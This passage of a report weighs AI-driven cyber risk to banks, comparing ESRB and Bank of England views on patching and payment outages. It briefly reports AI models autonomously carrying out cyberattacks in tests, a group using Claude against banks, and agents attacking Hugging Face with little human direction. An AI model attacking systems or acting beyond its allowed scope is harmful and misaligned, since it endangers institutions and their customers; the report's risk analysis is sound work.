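Fixing flaws quickly carries its own risk, because every patch must install safely. If each patch has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an outage, a firm that installs 20 a month has a 2% chance of at least one outage, while a firm that installs 400 has a 33% chance. The Bank of England expects more frequent patching, and therefore more risk of disruption, in all three of its scenarios. Mozilla has already fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

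The ESRB and the Bank of England differ on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, because banks must test changes before making them and often depend on slow suppliers or old systems. The Bank of England thinks the outcome depends on how quickly AI models improve, how soon attackers get them and how fast firms adapt. The Bank's position seems better supported, because the published tests provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended banks.

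### What attackers have done so far

In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that AI models had planned and carried out cyberattacks autonomously in test environments, but that this did not show they could reliably attack well-defended real targets. He added that organizations seemed to have used the most capable models mainly to find and fix flaws.

Real attacks have come closer to the financial system since AI systems began doing most of the work of attacking. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude targeted banks, among others, but people still approved the main steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted with much less human direction, but they were looking for help with a benchmark and did not interrupt payments or start a bank run.

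Payment failures have spread without any AI attacker. In March 2020, criminals attacked Finastra, which provides payment services to banks. Finastra disconnected its servers, leaving some customers unable to use them. Adrian and colleagues also cite technical failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025, which affected important financial markets. There is therefore better evidence that a payment outage can spread than that an autonomous AI attacker could cause one at a well-defended bank. Larger crises, in which an AI attack disables several banks at once or sets off a run, exist only in simulations and hypothetical scenarios.
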